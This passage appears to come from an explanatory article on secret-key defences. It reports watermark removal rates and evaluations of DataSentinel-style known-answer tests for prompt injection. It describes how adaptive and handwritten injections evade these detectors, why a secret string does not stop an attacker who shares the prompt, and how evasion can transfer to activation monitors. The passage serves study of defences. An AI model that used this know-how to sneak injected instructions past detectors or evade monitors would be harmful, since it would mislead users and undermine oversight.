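Randomised selection also didn't make the mark harder to remove. A standard paraphrasing program removed one of the marks from 2% of texts with one key and 1% with four. A stronger version, from the research on watermark stealing, removed it from 90% with one key and 88% with four. These tests don't cover averaging across keys, which could become possible if every answer used a new key. Aremu and colleagues accept that mixing pieces of several answers can make the marks harder to detect.

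With four keys, the detector rejected at most 3% of genuine texts. A text assembled from several genuine answers can also match two keys, so the researchers recommend reviewing such cases instead of treating them as proof of forgery.

### Repeating a secret string

Known-answer tests use a secret to detect prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in text that a language model will read. For example, a web page might contain a hidden sentence telling an AI assistant to recommend a fraudulent site. Before the assistant reads the page, the system gives the same text to a second model and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret random string. If the string is missing from the answer, the second model has probably followed an instruction in the text, so the system flags the page.

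Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *DataSentinel* that the basic test wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of injections from one strong attack. They improved the test by training the second model to be more easily distracted by injected instructions. The training alternated between generating injections that evaded the current model and teaching the model to fail the test when it read them.

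The trained detector wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean texts in the main tests. It missed at most 7% of injections from any of nine existing attacks, and usually none.

Liu and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks. In the strongest one, the attacker could inspect both models and knew everything except the seven-character string. The attacker optimised each injection against many random strings, much as attackers of image classifiers average over guessed keys. The detector missed at most 6% of these injections in six of the seven tasks.

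In the remaining task, both the application and the injection concerned whether a text was positive or negative, and the detector missed 87% of the injections. When the two tasks match, an attacker can change the application's answer by adding text that shifts the classification, without giving a new instruction. The test is designed to detect instructions, so there is little for it to find.

Later evaluations found much larger failures. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that cut the detection rate to as little as 1.5%, and the injected instructions succeeded up to 88% of the time. The attacker didn't need to inspect the models or run an optimisation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested DataSentinel on two of its original tasks, using an attack that learned from repeated attempts. The attack evaded DataSentinel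 in every case.

### Whether the string's secrecy mattered

The string has to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew it could tell the model to write it. A string of seven capital letters has about 8 billion possible values, but Choudhary and colleagues evaded the test without guessing the string.

An attacker who doesn't know the secret string can still write an injection that influences how the model responds to the test, because the model reads the string and the attacker's text in the same prompt. A longer string, or a new one for every text, wouldn't prevent this. Training the model to follow injected instructions more readily made the problem worse because it gave the attacker more control over the test.

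In a known-answer test, the model that holds the secret is also the one that the attacker is trying to control. Gmail instead uses its key in a program that scrambles the attacker's file and can't take instructions from it.

The original adaptive tests covered the secrecy of the string quite well by optimising against many possible values. They also included two handwritten attacks, which the trained detector caught almost every time. Better attacks that needed no access to the models still defeated the detector, so the earlier results mostly reflected the limits of the attacks Liu and colleagues had tried.

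Adding more detectors may not prevent evasion. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks got past several prompt-injection detectors, even when the detectors were combined. Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that evasion learned against some monitors of a model's internal activations can transfer to monitors that weren't used in the learning.
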